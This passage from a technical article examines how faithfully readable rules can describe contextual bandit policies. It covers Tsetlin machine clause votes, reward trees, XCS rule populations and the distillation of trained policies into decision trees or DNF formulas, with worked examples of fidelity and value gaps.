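The formulas for the simulated articles have the opposite problem. They cover four arms and 21 bits, and six of their seven clauses have between 16 and 21 literals. Arm 4's formula is a single clause that fixes every bit, so it is true for exactly one pattern. Arm 2's formula is also true for that pattern. Arm 1's formula is true whenever $x_4=0$. Of the 1,048,576 patterns with $x_4=1$, only 36 make any formula true. The thresholds must make many of the other patterns impossible, but for any that can occur, the formulas give the reader no arm, even though the bandit always picks one.

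### Votes that an OR leaves out

The formulas fail to determine the arm because the bandit compares vote sums. Seraj and colleagues use the OR rule only when $T$ is 1, but $T$ was at least 300 on all nine datasets.

An OR is true whether one clause is true or six hundred are. It also has no way to subtract, so it cannot represent negative votes. Two arms of the exercise app are enough to show the damage. Suppose their machines have learned these clauses, and all other clauses have weight 0:

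- Walk prompt: "NOT raining" with weight 3 and "NOT active yesterday" with weight 4, both positive, and "raining" with weight 3, negative.
- Stretch prompt: "raining" with weight 2 and "NOT active yesterday" with weight 1, both positive.

Joining the positive clauses gives "NOT raining OR NOT active yesterday" for walking and "raining OR NOT active yesterday" for stretching.

| Context | Walk DNF | Stretch DNF | Walk votes | Stretch votes | Greedy choice |
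|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy, active yesterday | false | true | −3 | 2 | stretch |
| Rainy, inactive yesterday | true | true | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | stretch |
| Dry, active yesterday | true | false | 3 | 0 | walk |
| Dry, inactive yesterday | true | true | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 | walk |

After an inactive day, both formulas are true whether or not it rains, but the greedy choice changes with the weather. No tie-break between the two formulas, such as "prefer walking", can reproduce that change, because the formulas have the same truth values in both contexts. Keeping the weights but dropping the negative clause isn't enough either, because walking would then beat stretching by 4 votes to 3 on a rainy day after an inactive one.

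Sharma and Granmo, two of the bandit paper's three authors, later helped make the same correction for Tsetlin machines in general. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, notes that earlier work used sums and disjunctions interchangeably, although 1 + 1 is 2 and "1 OR 1" is only 1. In one example, an enthusiastic film comment makes two positive clauses and one negative clause true. The machine classifies the comment as positive by majority vote, but if the clauses on each side were joined by OR, both sides would be true.

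Seraj and colleagues do not measure how often their formulas agree with the bandit's choices. They do address the formulas' length, replying that simple methods can shorten them and that the logical form of competing models could be immense. Shortening a formula doesn't account for the votes, because the simplified version is true in exactly the same contexts as the original. It may even hide the problem, since "$x_{10}$ OR ($x_{10}$ AND $x_2$)" is logically equivalent to "$x_{10}$", so one weak clause can absorb hundreds of longer ones whose votes decided the choice.

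The comparison with other models is plausible for neural networks, but Seraj and colleagues do not measure the networks' logical forms. The comparison is less plausible for a single decision tree, which needs only one clause per leaf.

### What a faithful printout needs

For the exercise app, an exact printout is short:

```
walk prompt      +3  NOT raining
                 +4  NOT active yesterday
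                 -3  raining
stretch prompt   +2  raining
                 +1  NOT active yesterday

Play the arm with the higher total.
If the totals are equal, play the walk prompt.
```

To determine the arm from the clauses, a reader needs each clause's weight and polarity and a rule for ties. The tie rule is easy to get wrong. Przybysz and colleagues define the output as 0 when the vote is tied, but their printed logical encoding makes it true.

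If the features are thresholds, the printout must also include their names and cut-offs. Newer software can do this, such as the package by Thambawita and colleagues, which can print "worst_perimeter>=105.9" where an older printout would have "x37". Even a complete printout covers only the greedy choice in a *snapshot*, meaning the policy at one round with learning frozen. The Iris formulas come from the Thompson sampling version, which fits new machines every round, and Seraj and colleagues do not state which round they printed.

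A table of points is less pleasant to read than a rule, but it can be turned into one. In the app, comparing the totals in all four contexts gives "if raining, stretch; else walk", which is simpler than either DNF made from the clauses. So a DNF can describe a Tsetlin bandit's greedy choice exactly, provided it is derived from comparing the totals. For Iris, a program could derive the rule by computing three totals for each of at most 625 possible contexts.

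There are too many possible 784-bit images of handwritten digits to list every context. Przybysz and colleagues instead encode the machine's vote exactly as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make the formula true. They give each clause its own variable, use counters to add up the true clauses on each side of the vote, and compare the two totals. A bandit version would also have to compare totals between arms.

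With this encoding, the solver can search for an input on which two machines disagree. Przybysz and colleagues tried it on two machines trained with identical settings on film reviews. Both had a test accuracy of 82.53%, but they were not equivalent and disagreed on one of 100 test reviews. The method slows down as machines grow. For their largest digit model, the solver checked all 200 test images for robustness to a change of one pixel, but finished none within five minutes when up to five pixels could change.

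### Shortening the clauses

According to *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025), machines trained on large datasets usually have hundreds or thousands of clauses, so an exact printout is too long to inspect by hand. The paper suggests ranking the original features by how often or how heavily the clauses use them. Such a ranking can show that rain matters, but not which arm the bandit plays when it rains.

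Other work shortens the clauses. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) limits clause length during training. Once a clause exceeds the limit, Type I feedback only pushes literals out. *ETHEREAL* (Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev, 2025) alternates ordinary training with a step that removes every literal found in both positive and negative clauses, on the theory that such literals mostly cancel out. Later training can restore a literal that turns out to matter.

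| Method and dataset | Literals per clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8, BBC sports articles | 44.1 → 1.9 | 94.1% → 99.1% |
| Limit of 64, IMDb film reviews | 27.0 → 4.1 | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Limit of 32, R8 news | 21.8 → 1.4 | 95.8% → 95.3% |
| Limit of 1, California house prices | 20.2 → 1.1 | 65.8% → 59.3% |
| Removing shared literals, MNIST digits | 36.3 → 19.4 | 95.8% → 95.0% |

These reductions are large and lose little or no accuracy, except where the limit is very tight. A tighter limit can also produce longer clauses, because the limit does not restrict Type II feedback. On CIFAR-2, a two-class image task, a limit of one literal gave an average of 30.8 literals per clause and 69.8% accuracy, while a limit of eight gave 6.8 literals per clause and 91.2% accuracy.

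Some policies need combinations of features. Suppose a walk prompt works on rainy days after activity and on dry days after rest, but not otherwise. Clauses with one literal each cannot represent this, however many votes they have. Removing shared literals is also risky, since "raining" would appear in both positive and negative clauses and be essential to both. Duan and colleagues report small losses on datasets that depend on many interacting features. Across six of their eight datasets, the method removed 39% to 88% of the literals and lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. On the other two, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

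*Learning Minimalistic Tsetlin Machine Clauses with Markov Boundary-Guided Pruning* (2023) goes further by adding a third kind of feedback that removes literals outside the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that carries all the available information about the target. On MNIST, this shortened clauses from about 40 literals to fewer than five without reducing accuracy.

These three methods act during training, so the machine makes its decisions with the shorter clauses. If a bandit used them, they could lower its reward but would not create a mismatch between the rules and the policy. None of the experiments involved a bandit, though, and a tight limit might do more harm to a learner that must explore, while it still has few records.

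Pruning a Tsetlin machine after training produces a different model. In *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level*, Yadav, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) delete the literals that appear least often across a trained machine's clauses. With 30% pruned, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.0% on 50-word restaurant reviews and rose from 82.7% to 91.5% on 200-word reviews. In both cases, even the improvement, pruning changed at least 8% of the decisions, so a bandit's owner who pruned a copy to explain the original would be describing a noticeably different policy. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that some clauses remain very large after losing more than half their literals.

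Merging identical clauses within an arm shortens the list without changing any decisions. A program can add the clauses' weights, counting those of negative clauses as negative, so every total stays the same. This would help most after clause length has been limited. The machine for BBC sports articles had 8,000 clauses averaging 1.9 literals, which still makes about 15,000 literals, but clauses that short are likely to include many duplicates because $n$ features allow only $2n$ different clauses of one literal.

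## Decision trees and evolved rules inside the bandit

Seraj and colleagues took the resampling for their Tsetlin bandit from TreeBootstrap, an earlier bandit that predicts rewards with decision trees. Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues (2017), in *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees*, chose trees partly because people can read them. A small tree is easier to read than a thousand weighted clauses. But these trees predict rewards, so a reader still has to compare them to find out which arm the bandit prefers.

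### One reward tree per arm

In TreeBootstrap, each arm has its own tree, and the leaves hold success rates instead of arms. The exercise app's tree for walk prompts might split on whether it is raining and predict a success rate of 0.60 on dry days and 0.40 on rainy ones. As in the Tsetlin version, the algorithm refits every arm's model to resampled records in each round and plays the arm with the highest predicted success rate, so users don't have to set an exploration rate. It grows the trees with CART, a standard method that adds one split at a time and then prunes the tree, using cross-validation to choose the depth.

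With resampling, a bandit can abandon an arm after one failed trial. To prevent this, Elmachtoub and colleagues play each arm in their experiments until it succeeds once or fails a set number of times. They also suggest starting each arm with one invented success and one invented failure.

TreeHeuristic is a version that needs less computation. It keeps one tree per arm, fitted to the arm's actual records, and finds the leaf that the context falls into. If that leaf holds $N_1$ successes and $N_0$ failures, the algorithm draws a success rate from a Beta distribution with parameters $N_1+1$ and $N_0+1$, which describes how plausible each rate is given those records. It then plays the arm with the highest draw and updates only that arm's tree.

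Suppose the walk prompt has 6 successes and 4 failures in its leaf, and the stretch prompt has 5 of each. The stretch prompt gets the higher draw about 33% of the time. With ten times as many records at the same rates, this falls to about 8%. The trees stay the same while the draws vary, so TreeHeuristic's exploration comes only from uncertainty about the rates in the leaves. TreeBootstrap also accounts for the possibility that a tree has the wrong splits, since a different resample can produce different ones. This makes it more robust in principle, but makes it harder for a reader to tell which trees represent the policy.

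### How close resampling comes to Thompson sampling

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the two become alike as records accumulate, though only for a bandit without contexts. Let arm $a$ have $n_a$ records with an observed success rate of $p_a$, including at least one success and one failure. Thompson sampling, as they define it here, draws a rate from a Beta distribution with parameters $n_ap_a$ and $n_a(1-p_a)$. Resampling draws a number of successes from a binomial distribution and divides it by $n_a$. Both draws have mean $p_a$, and their variances are nearly equal, at $p_a(1-p_a)/(n_a+1)$ and $p_a(1-p_a)/n_a$. The theorem bounds the difference in how often the two methods choose an arm:

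$$\big|P(\text{Thompson plays }a)-P(\text{resampling plays }a)\big|\le C_a\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $C_a$ depends on the observed success rates but not on the number of records. At fixed success rates, four times as many records for every arm halve the bound. The theorem does not cover trees, whose questions also change between resamples.

### Results with trees

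The first test simulated a sports website that shows each visitor one of four advertisements. The context had four yes-or-no features, and each advertisement's true click rates came from its own decision tree, so tree learners could in theory reach zero regret. Both tree methods came close to zero regret per visitor after enough visitors and beat the methods that did not use trees.

The other tests used four classification datasets, with a reward for naming the right class. The linear method LinUCB and its logistic version did better than TreeBootstrap on Adult and Census, while the tree methods did better on Covertype and Shuttle. TreeHeuristic matched or beat TreeBootstrap on all four datasets, so TreeBootstrap's extra exploration of tree structures had no visible benefit in these tests.

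The two defeats are less clear than they look, because Elmachtoub and colleagues reported the linear and logistic methods at their best exploration setting, which nobody would know in advance. On Adult, both tree methods beat LinUCB in at least half of the six settings tried. Elmachtoub and colleagues also argue that trees will capture the truth given enough data. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to measure regret relative to trees trained offline on full labels, which they made because they expect trees to always miss part of any real dataset.

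### From reward trees to a choice

Suppose the app has only two arms, and these are their reward trees:

```
walk prompt              stretch prompt

raining?                 active yesterday?
├─ yes: 0.40             ├─ yes: 0.30
└─ no:  0.60             └─ no:  0.50
```

Each tree asks a single question, yet neither one gives a rule for choosing an arm. To get that rule, a reader has to take every combination of a walk leaf with a stretch leaf and compare the two rates:

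| Context | Walk | Stretch | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy, active yesterday | 0.40 | 0.30 | walk |
| Rainy, inactive yesterday | 0.40 | 0.50 | stretch |
| Dry, active yesterday | 0.60 | 0.30 | walk |
| Dry, inactive yesterday | 0.60 | 0.50 | walk |

The app prefers stretching only when "raining AND NOT active yesterday" is true, and neither tree contains that clause. Someone who saw only the walk tree might conclude that rain makes the app switch to stretching, which is wrong after an active day. The trees can also contain questions that don't affect the choice. If the walk prompt's rate on rainy days were 0.51, the app would prefer walking in all four contexts, but both trees would look much the same.

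A program can do the comparison by attaching a copy of the stretch tree to each leaf of the walk tree, labelling each new leaf with the better arm, and removing any question whose answers all lead to the same arm. In the app this gives:

```
raining?
├─ no:  walk
└─ yes: active yesterday?
        ├─ yes: walk
        └─ no:  stretch
```

With more arms, the program attaches the next arm's tree to every leaf it has so far. If each of the $K$ arms has a tree with $L$ leaves, there are up to $L^K$ regions to compare. Three trees of depth four, with at most 16 leaves each, make up to 4,096 regions. With the 12 arms of the Adult dataset, the limit would be $16^{12}$, or about 280 trillion.

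Trees only reach this limit if they split on different features. If all three trees split only on the step count, their 45 thresholds would divide it into at most 46 intervals. In the advertising simulation, four yes-or-no features allow only 16 contexts, so a table of 16 rows gives the greedy choice however many leaves the trees have. The program can also skip many comparisons. For example, a walk prompt's rate on dry days is 0.60, higher than the rate at any leaf of the stretch tree, so the program never needs to attach the stretch tree there.

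Elmachtoub and colleagues call decision trees "highly interpretable" and print the tree for a golf club advertisement as an example. That tree shows who clicks on the advertisement, but not when the bandit would show it instead of the other three. In TreeBootstrap, even the combined tree describes only the data resampled in a single round.

### Trees whose leaves name arms

BanditForest, an earlier method, grows trees that choose arms directly. Féraud, Allesiardo and colleagues (2015), in *Random Forest for the Contextual Bandit Problem*, judge a yes-or-no feature by the reward a policy could earn if it knew only that feature:

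$$\mu^i=\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}}P(x_i=v)\,\max_k \mathbb{E}[\text{reward of arm }k\mid x_i=v].$$

In their toy example, always playing the better of two arms earns 7/16 on average. A policy that uses the first feature earns 3/4, and one that uses the second earns 15/32, so the tree splits on the first feature at the root. The algorithm drops features whose estimated value is clearly below the leader's until one remains, then repeats the search on each branch. At each leaf, it eliminates arms in a similar way until one is left. Under this measure, a split that predicts reward well but never changes the best arm has no value, although a tree built to predict reward might put it first.

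A single tree of this kind is already a rule for choosing an arm. But the method lets a forest of randomized trees vote, and on the Forest Cover Type dataset a forest of 100 trees earned more reward than a single tree at every depth tested. Voting brings back the problem of combinations, even in a small forest. In tests by Elmachtoub and colleagues, BanditForest did best on the Adult dataset with three trees of depth two, whose leaves can combine in up to 64 ways.

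BanditForest also explores for a long time because it keeps trying the remaining arms until it has finished learning the paths that apply to a context. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of features but doubles with each extra level of depth. Féraud and colleagues ran it for ten million rounds, and it clearly beat LinUCB on three datasets. Elmachtoub and colleagues found that it spent most of their experiments in pure exploration.

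Later tree bandits have mostly given up on readable rules in exchange for lower regret. Nilsson, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits*, criticize TreeBootstrap because single trees are less accurate than ensembles and because one tree per arm scales badly to many arms. (They also describe BanditForest as limited to trees of depth one. Féraud and colleagues in fact stack one-question trees into deeper ones, and used depths of 10 to 18 in their main comparison.)

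Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add up 100 trees per arm in *BFTS*. Over 10,000 rounds, their method had an average regret of 1,539 on Adult and 107 on Shuttle, compared with 1,772 and 767 for LinUCB. They also tested it on records from Drink Less, an app that sends notifications to people at risk of hazardous drinking. Estimated engagement was 38% higher than under the original random policy, but only 1.5% higher than under a tuned linear method.

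For interpretation, Deng and colleagues report the share of tree splits that use each feature. The top three are days since download (0.192), a drinking-risk score (0.138) and age (0.128). Deng and colleagues call these the vast majority of the splits, although they add up to 46%. The shares do not include any rule for when to send a message.

### A bandit that picks a tree

*Contextual Decision Trees* (Aldinucci, Civitelli and colleagues, 2022) uses readable trees in the opposite role, as the arms of the bandit. The method first trains a random forest of 50 trees, each at most four questions deep, on an ordinary prediction task. The bandit then chooses one tree for each case, and that tree alone makes the prediction. In classification, the reward is +1 if the chosen tree is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a neural network learns which tree to pick.

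This gives each case a short rule, which is the path it takes through its tree. On five classification datasets, the method was 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a single CART tree, and on three of them it was also more accurate than the whole forest. On the spam dataset, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 88.8% for the single tree and 90.8% for the forest.

The rule is local, however. If the app's selector sends one user to a tree that splits on rain and another to a tree that splits on yesterday's activity, each user can read the conditions that led to their own prediction. Neither can learn why they got that tree, or whether a small change in the context would have led to another one. Aldinucci and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is itself a black box. Since the selector is the bandit policy, the method doesn't provide rules for the policy, which is what rule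 extraction is meant to explain.

The selector may be easier to explain than it sounds, because after the first few dozen passes through the data it kept choosing the same two or three trees. A rule for choosing among three trees could be quite short, but the paper does not try to find one.

### Evolving the rules with XCS

XCS is a much older way to learn rules from trial and error. Stewart Wilson introduced it in 1995, and *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces its origins to John Holland's work in the 1970s. In single-step tasks, XCS is given a case, picks an action and receives a payoff for that action only, the same feedback a contextual bandit gets.

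Each rule has a condition, an arm and a predicted payoff. In the original notation, the condition is a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # means that the feature doesn't matter. With "raining" first and "active yesterday" second, "0#" is the clause "NOT raining". One round works like this:

1. XCS collects all the rules whose conditions are true in the context. If there are none, it creates one.
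2. For each arm, it averages the predicted payoffs of the matching rules, giving more weight to fitter rules.
3. It plays the arm with the highest average, or sometimes a random arm.
4. It updates the matching rules for the arm it played.
5. At intervals, it picks two fit rules from that group, recombines and mutates copies of them, and deletes other rules if the population is over its limit.

Suppose two walk rules match on a dry day after an inactive one. "NOT raining" predicts 0.60 and has a fitness of 0.8, while "NOT active yesterday" predicts 0.50 and has a fitness of 0.2. The prediction for a walk prompt is then $0.8\times0.60+0.2\times0.50=0.58$. The weights add up to 1, so the sum needs no division.

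Fitness depends on how accurately a rule predicts, and not on how much reward it brings. If $\varepsilon$ is the rule's average absolute error, its accuracy is

$$\kappa=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \varepsilon<\varepsilon_0,\\ \alpha(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^{-\nu} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$, $\alpha$ and $\nu$ are constants. XCS divides this by the total accuracy of the rules it updates in the same round, and moves the rule's fitness toward the result. If two rules are equally accurate, the more general one matches more often and so gets more chances to reproduce, which favours short conditions.

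In XCS, a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of zero is as fit as one that correctly predicts success, so XCS keeps many rules about arms that it would never play in those contexts. For example, "If raining, walk prompt" can be a very fit rule because it correctly predicts that walk prompts fail in the rain. As with reward trees, a reader therefore has to compare the predictions for all the arms.

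Noisy rewards are a more serious difficulty. In the app's reward trees, a walk prompt works 60% of the time on dry days and 40% on rainy ones. The walk rule "NOT raining" correctly predicts an average reward of 0.60, but each reward is 0 or 1, so the rule's average error is 0.48. If half of the days are rainy, the rule "NOT active yesterday" predicts 0.50 for walk prompts and has an error of 0.50. With $\nu=5$, a common setting, the formula makes the better rule only about 23% more accurate. If rewards were perfectly predictable, the right rule would have an accuracy of 1, and a rule that was right half the time would have an accuracy close to 0. Bull mentions evidence that ZCS, a simpler predecessor of XCS that bases fitness on payoff, outperforms XCS in some noisy tasks.

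### Compacting the rule set

XCS evolves large populations of rules. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested XCS on three single-step tasks that paid 1,000 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The standard version ended with an average of 410 rules on a small logic problem, 2,760 on a picture of Mario and 3,943 on breast cancer data. The picture has 256 pixels in seven colours, so a table of the payoff for each colour at each pixel would need only 1,792 entries.

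Compaction removes rules after training. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) argues that populations of over 1,500 rules in a related system remain interpretable, partly because compaction can shrink them and partly because only the matching rules affect any one decision. The second reason helps with understanding a single decision, but not with checking the whole policy.

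Bishop and Gallagher (2020), in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning*, measured how compaction affects the choices. They used a variant called XCSF on a reinforcement learning task, crossing a frozen lake on a grid of 64 cells without falling into a hole. For each pair of cell and move, their algorithm keeps the fittest matching rules until they hold a set share of the total fitness. It then deletes every rule that it has not kept for at least one pair. Compaction always leaves at least one rule for each pair.

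The population started with a limit of 5,000 rules, counting duplicates. At the strongest setting, the algorithm keeps only enough rules to hold 1% of the fitness, which usually means one rule per combination. With four moves, fewer than 256 different rules can then survive. (Bishop and Gallagher plot the actual counts without printing them. Their curves show a large drop in the number of different rules and a moderate drop when duplicates count.)

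On the version of the lake where the learner sometimes slips, it chose the best move in an average of 83% of cells across 30 runs before compaction and 81% after. Keeping the least fit rules instead lowered the average to 62%, so fitness is a useful guide to which rules matter. Although the average loss from compaction was small, two runs that had reached the goal reliably no longer managed 100 successes in 150 attempts. The averages also don't measure how often compaction changed a move, since a run can lose some correct moves and gain others.

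Other systems, such as SupRB-ES, are designed to select a small rule set from the start. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) reports 1,898 rules for uncompacted XCSF on one numerical prediction dataset, while SupRB-ES averages between 5.5 and 45.7 rules across the six datasets in the comparison.

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2022), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, evolve whole policies instead of single rules. One of their two systems uses decision lists, in which the first matching rule determines the action, so a reader has no payoffs to compare. The other resolves conflicts by rule strength, and it outperformed XCS on very slippery lakes with fewer rules. Both need much more computation because they must run every candidate policy in full. This is practical in a simulator, but a live bandit would have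 to try bad policies on real users to identify them.

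## Copying a trained policy into rules

Bandits such as LinUCB contain only numerical weights and no rules. Distillation can still turn such a policy into rules, because anyone who can run the policy can find out which arm it picks in any context. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), a paper on the neural controllers of simulated creatures, defines the task as a search. Given a trained policy $\pi$ and a set $M$ of candidate symbolic policies, the aim is to find

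$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in M}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[m(x_i)=\pi(x_i)\big],$$

the candidate that picks the same action as $\pi$ in the largest share of $N$ sampled situations. The paper adds a preference for compact candidates. Without it, a table listing every sampled situation would get a perfect score.

### The procedure

For a bandit, distillation goes like this:

1. Freeze a snapshot, so that every query goes to the same policy.
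2. Collect contexts, usually from the log.
3. Query the snapshot in each context and record its answer as a label.
4. Fit a small tree or rule list to the labels.
5. Convert the paths of a tree into one DNF formula per arm.
6. Prune the result.
7. Run the rules and the snapshot on fresh contexts and count the disagreements.

The queries in step 3 send no messages to users, so a program can make millions of them. In reinforcement learning, the copy's mistakes can lead it into situations that the original never encountered, so methods such as DAgger and VIPER also query the original in situations that the copy reaches. These extra queries are unnecessary for a bandit if its contexts don't depend on the arms it chose earlier.

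The contexts collected in step 2 determine how much each kind of mistake lowers fidelity. If storms make up 1% of the log, a tree that doesn't test for storms can reach 99% fidelity and still send walk prompts in every storm. If behavior in storms matters, the sample should include more of them. When few contexts are possible, a program can label them all. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) labelled all 16,944 situations that can arise for a reinforcement-learning agent that must fetch a key and open a door.

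For step 4, Ringer and Tokic fit an ordinary classification tree. Garrido-Merchán builds a decision list instead. His program repeatedly adds the clause with the highest product of coverage (how much of the remaining data it matches) and precision (how often its action is right for the data it matches). The list ends with a default, which is the most common action in the data still unmatched.

Removing questions that never change the chosen arm does not affect fidelity or reward. Other pruning shortens the rules but loses some fidelity or reward. The best method in Ringer and Tokic's tests deletes the nodes that the running policy visits least, and restores them if the average reward falls too far. In a simulated moon landing, the tree earned 90% of the original network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 116 leaves and 78% with 32. The increase from 116 to 32 leaves may be mostly chance,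 since the standard deviations are between about 40% and 120% of the averages.

Visit counts are also a poor guide to which branches to keep when someone is checking a bandit. The branch about storms would be one of the first pruned, and removing it would barely lower the average reward.

### Which answer to record

Step 3 can record the greedy choice, an arm that the policy draws, its probabilities for all the arms, or its estimated rewards.

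Greedy choices give clean labels because a snapshot of the policy always makes the same greedy choice in the same context. Garrido-Merchán records the action with the highest probability, which is often the greedy choice but may not be under Thompson sampling. Suppose that, given the app's records, a walk prompt is certain to work 50% of the time, while there is a 60% chance that a stretch prompt works 55% of the time and a 40% chance that it works only 20% of the time. The average estimate for stretching is 41%, so walking is the greedy choice, but stretching is the most probable action because Thompson sampling chooses it in 60% of rounds.

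Sampled arms make noisy labels. If a policy plays one arm 55% of the time and another 45%, a leaf with 25 sampled labels has the wrong majority about 31% of the time. A tree that keeps splitting will also fit its conditions to random draws. A program can avoid this noise by querying the snapshot directly, but a log may contain only sampled arms.

Arm probabilities used as labels preserve the policy's exploration, and a tree can average them in each leaf. Estimated rewards are the most useful labels for finding the greedy choice, because they also show how much estimated reward is lost by choosing any other arm. Estimated rewards leave out the UCB bonus, so predicting which arms a UCB bandit will play requires recording the sum of each arm's estimated reward and its bonus instead.

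### Weighting mistakes by their cost

When rules $m$ replace a greedy policy $\pi$, the value gap is

$$V(\pi)-V(m)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f^*(x,\pi(x))-f^*(x,m(x))\big].$$

The rules can lose reward relative to the trained policy only in contexts where the two choose different actions. Garrido-Merchán proves a general bound for reinforcement learning that, for a single round, limits the expected loss to $2R_{\max}$ times the disagreement rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss can't exceed the disagreement rate, so rules with 95% fidelity lose at most 0.05 per round on average. They often lose much less, because the loss also depends on how much the rewards of the two actions differ.

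Suppose the app has two arms and a snapshot with these estimates, which happen to be correct:

| Context | Share of rounds | Walk prompt | No message | Greedy choice | Cost of the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, inactive yesterday | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | walk | 0.30 |
| Dry, active yesterday | 15% | 0.48 | 0.50 | no message | 0.02 |
| Rainy, inactive yesterday | 5% | 0.10 | 0.50 | no message | 0.40 |
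| Rainy, active yesterday | 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | no message | 0.40 |

If the rules can use only one condition, there are two serious candidates. "If active yesterday, no message; else walk" differs from the policy only on rainy days after an inactive day, so it has 95% fidelity and loses $0.05\times0.40=0.020$ per round. "If raining, no message; else walk" differs only on dry days after an active day. Its fidelity is lower, at 85%, but it loses only $0.15\times0.02=0.003$ per round.

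A tree learner that counts mistakes can choose a different rule from one that weights each context by the reward lost through a mistake. With more than two arms, the lost reward depends on which wrong arm the rules choose, so the learner should assign each leaf the arm with the highest average estimated reward in that leaf.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, building trees to maximize reward instead of classification accuracy. On several tasks, its trees improved in both reward and agreement with the original network, though the app example shows that one can improve without the other.

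Cost weighting is less suitable for an audit, because the weights come from the policy's own estimates. If the snapshot greatly overestimates how well walk prompts work in storms, a weighted learner will give mistakes there little weight or even favor the wrong action.

When the goal is reward, the rules can also be improved beyond the original policy. Garrido-Merchán's program edits its rules and keeps an edit only if an exact calculation shows that it increases the reward. On the key-and-door task, the edited rules beat an original policy with limited training in all 15 runs.

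### A diagonal boundary

Some policies take many rules to copy, whatever the labels and weights. One example is a policy that plays arm 1 when $x_1>x_2$ and arm 2 otherwise, with contexts $(x_1,x_2)$ spread evenly over the unit square. LinUCB can easily learn this as its greedy choice, since it compares linear functions of the features. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase.

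One way to build the staircase is to cut $x_1$ into $n$ equal columns and give each column one threshold on $x_2$, set where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. With five columns, the rule for the middle one is "if $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, play arm 1 when $x_2<0.5$, and arm 2 otherwise". Each column has two leaves, so the tree has $2n$ leaves.

The mistakes in a column fill two right triangles between the diagonal and the threshold. The short sides of each triangle have length $1/(2n)$, so its area is $1/(8n^2)$. There are $2n$ triangles, and the total disagreement is

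$$2n\times\frac{1}{8n^2}=\frac{1}{4n}.$$

To find the value gap, suppose also that the reward of arm 1 is $x_1$ and the reward of arm 2 is $x_2$. A mistake then reduces the reward by $|x_1-x_2|$, and integrating this loss over the triangles gives a value gap of $1/(24n^2)$.

| Columns | Leaves | Fidelity | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 95% | 0.0017 |
| 25 | 50 | 99% | 0.00007 |
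| 250 | 500 | 99.9% | 0.0000007 |

Raising fidelity from 95% to 99% takes 50 leaves instead of 10. The extra leaves recover almost no reward, because the smaller tree's mistakes lie close to the diagonal, where the two arms earn nearly the same reward. The larger tree may be worth using to predict the policy's choices, but not to replace the policy.

The policy can be written as one linear inequality, $x_1>x_2$, but expressing it with single-feature thresholds takes many of them. If the two features are today's and yesterday's step counts, adding the yes-or-no feature "more steps today than yesterday" shrinks the tree to two leaves. Conversely, a policy that plays arm 1 when exactly one of "raining" and "active yesterday" is true needs a tree with only four leaves, but no single linear inequality can express it.

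Copying a slanted boundary takes many more rules as the number of features grows. Garrido-Merchán proves that threshold rules can match a policy as closely as desired, with disagreement falling in proportion to $1/B$ when each feature is split into $B$ intervals. But for a slanted boundary in $d$ features, the number of rules grows at least as fast as $B^{d-1}$. With four features, doubling $B$ therefore requires about eight times as many rules.

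He also gives a case where a better vocabulary makes a large difference. In another key-and-door task, his program copied an agent's policy into nine clauses about objects and directions, such as "move along the shortest path to the goal". The program derived the clauses from an 8×8 grid, but they also worked on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. Decision trees over cell coordinates did equally well on the 8×8 grid but earned no reward on the others. The clauses are short partly because each mention of a shortest path calls a search program, which a reader has to understand or trust.

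### A network that becomes a formula

Another option is to copy the policy into a network that already has the shape of a DNF formula. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, designed such a network for reinforcement learning. Each feature enters as 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A first layer of AND nodes computes the clauses, and a second layer of OR nodes combines them into actions. An AND node outputs

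$$y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_ix_i+\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

and counts as true if $y>0$. For the clause "NOT raining AND active yesterday", the weights are −6 and 6, and the constant term is $6-12=-6$. On a dry day after an active one, the sum inside the brackets is $6+6-6=6$, so the node is true. On a dry day after an inactive one, it is $6-6-6=-6$, so the node is false. OR nodes use the same formula with the sign of the constant term reversed.

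During training, the weights can take any values, so ordinary gradient methods work. The network can learn from rewards or from another network's action probabilities. A softmax in the last layer makes the action probabilities add up to 1.

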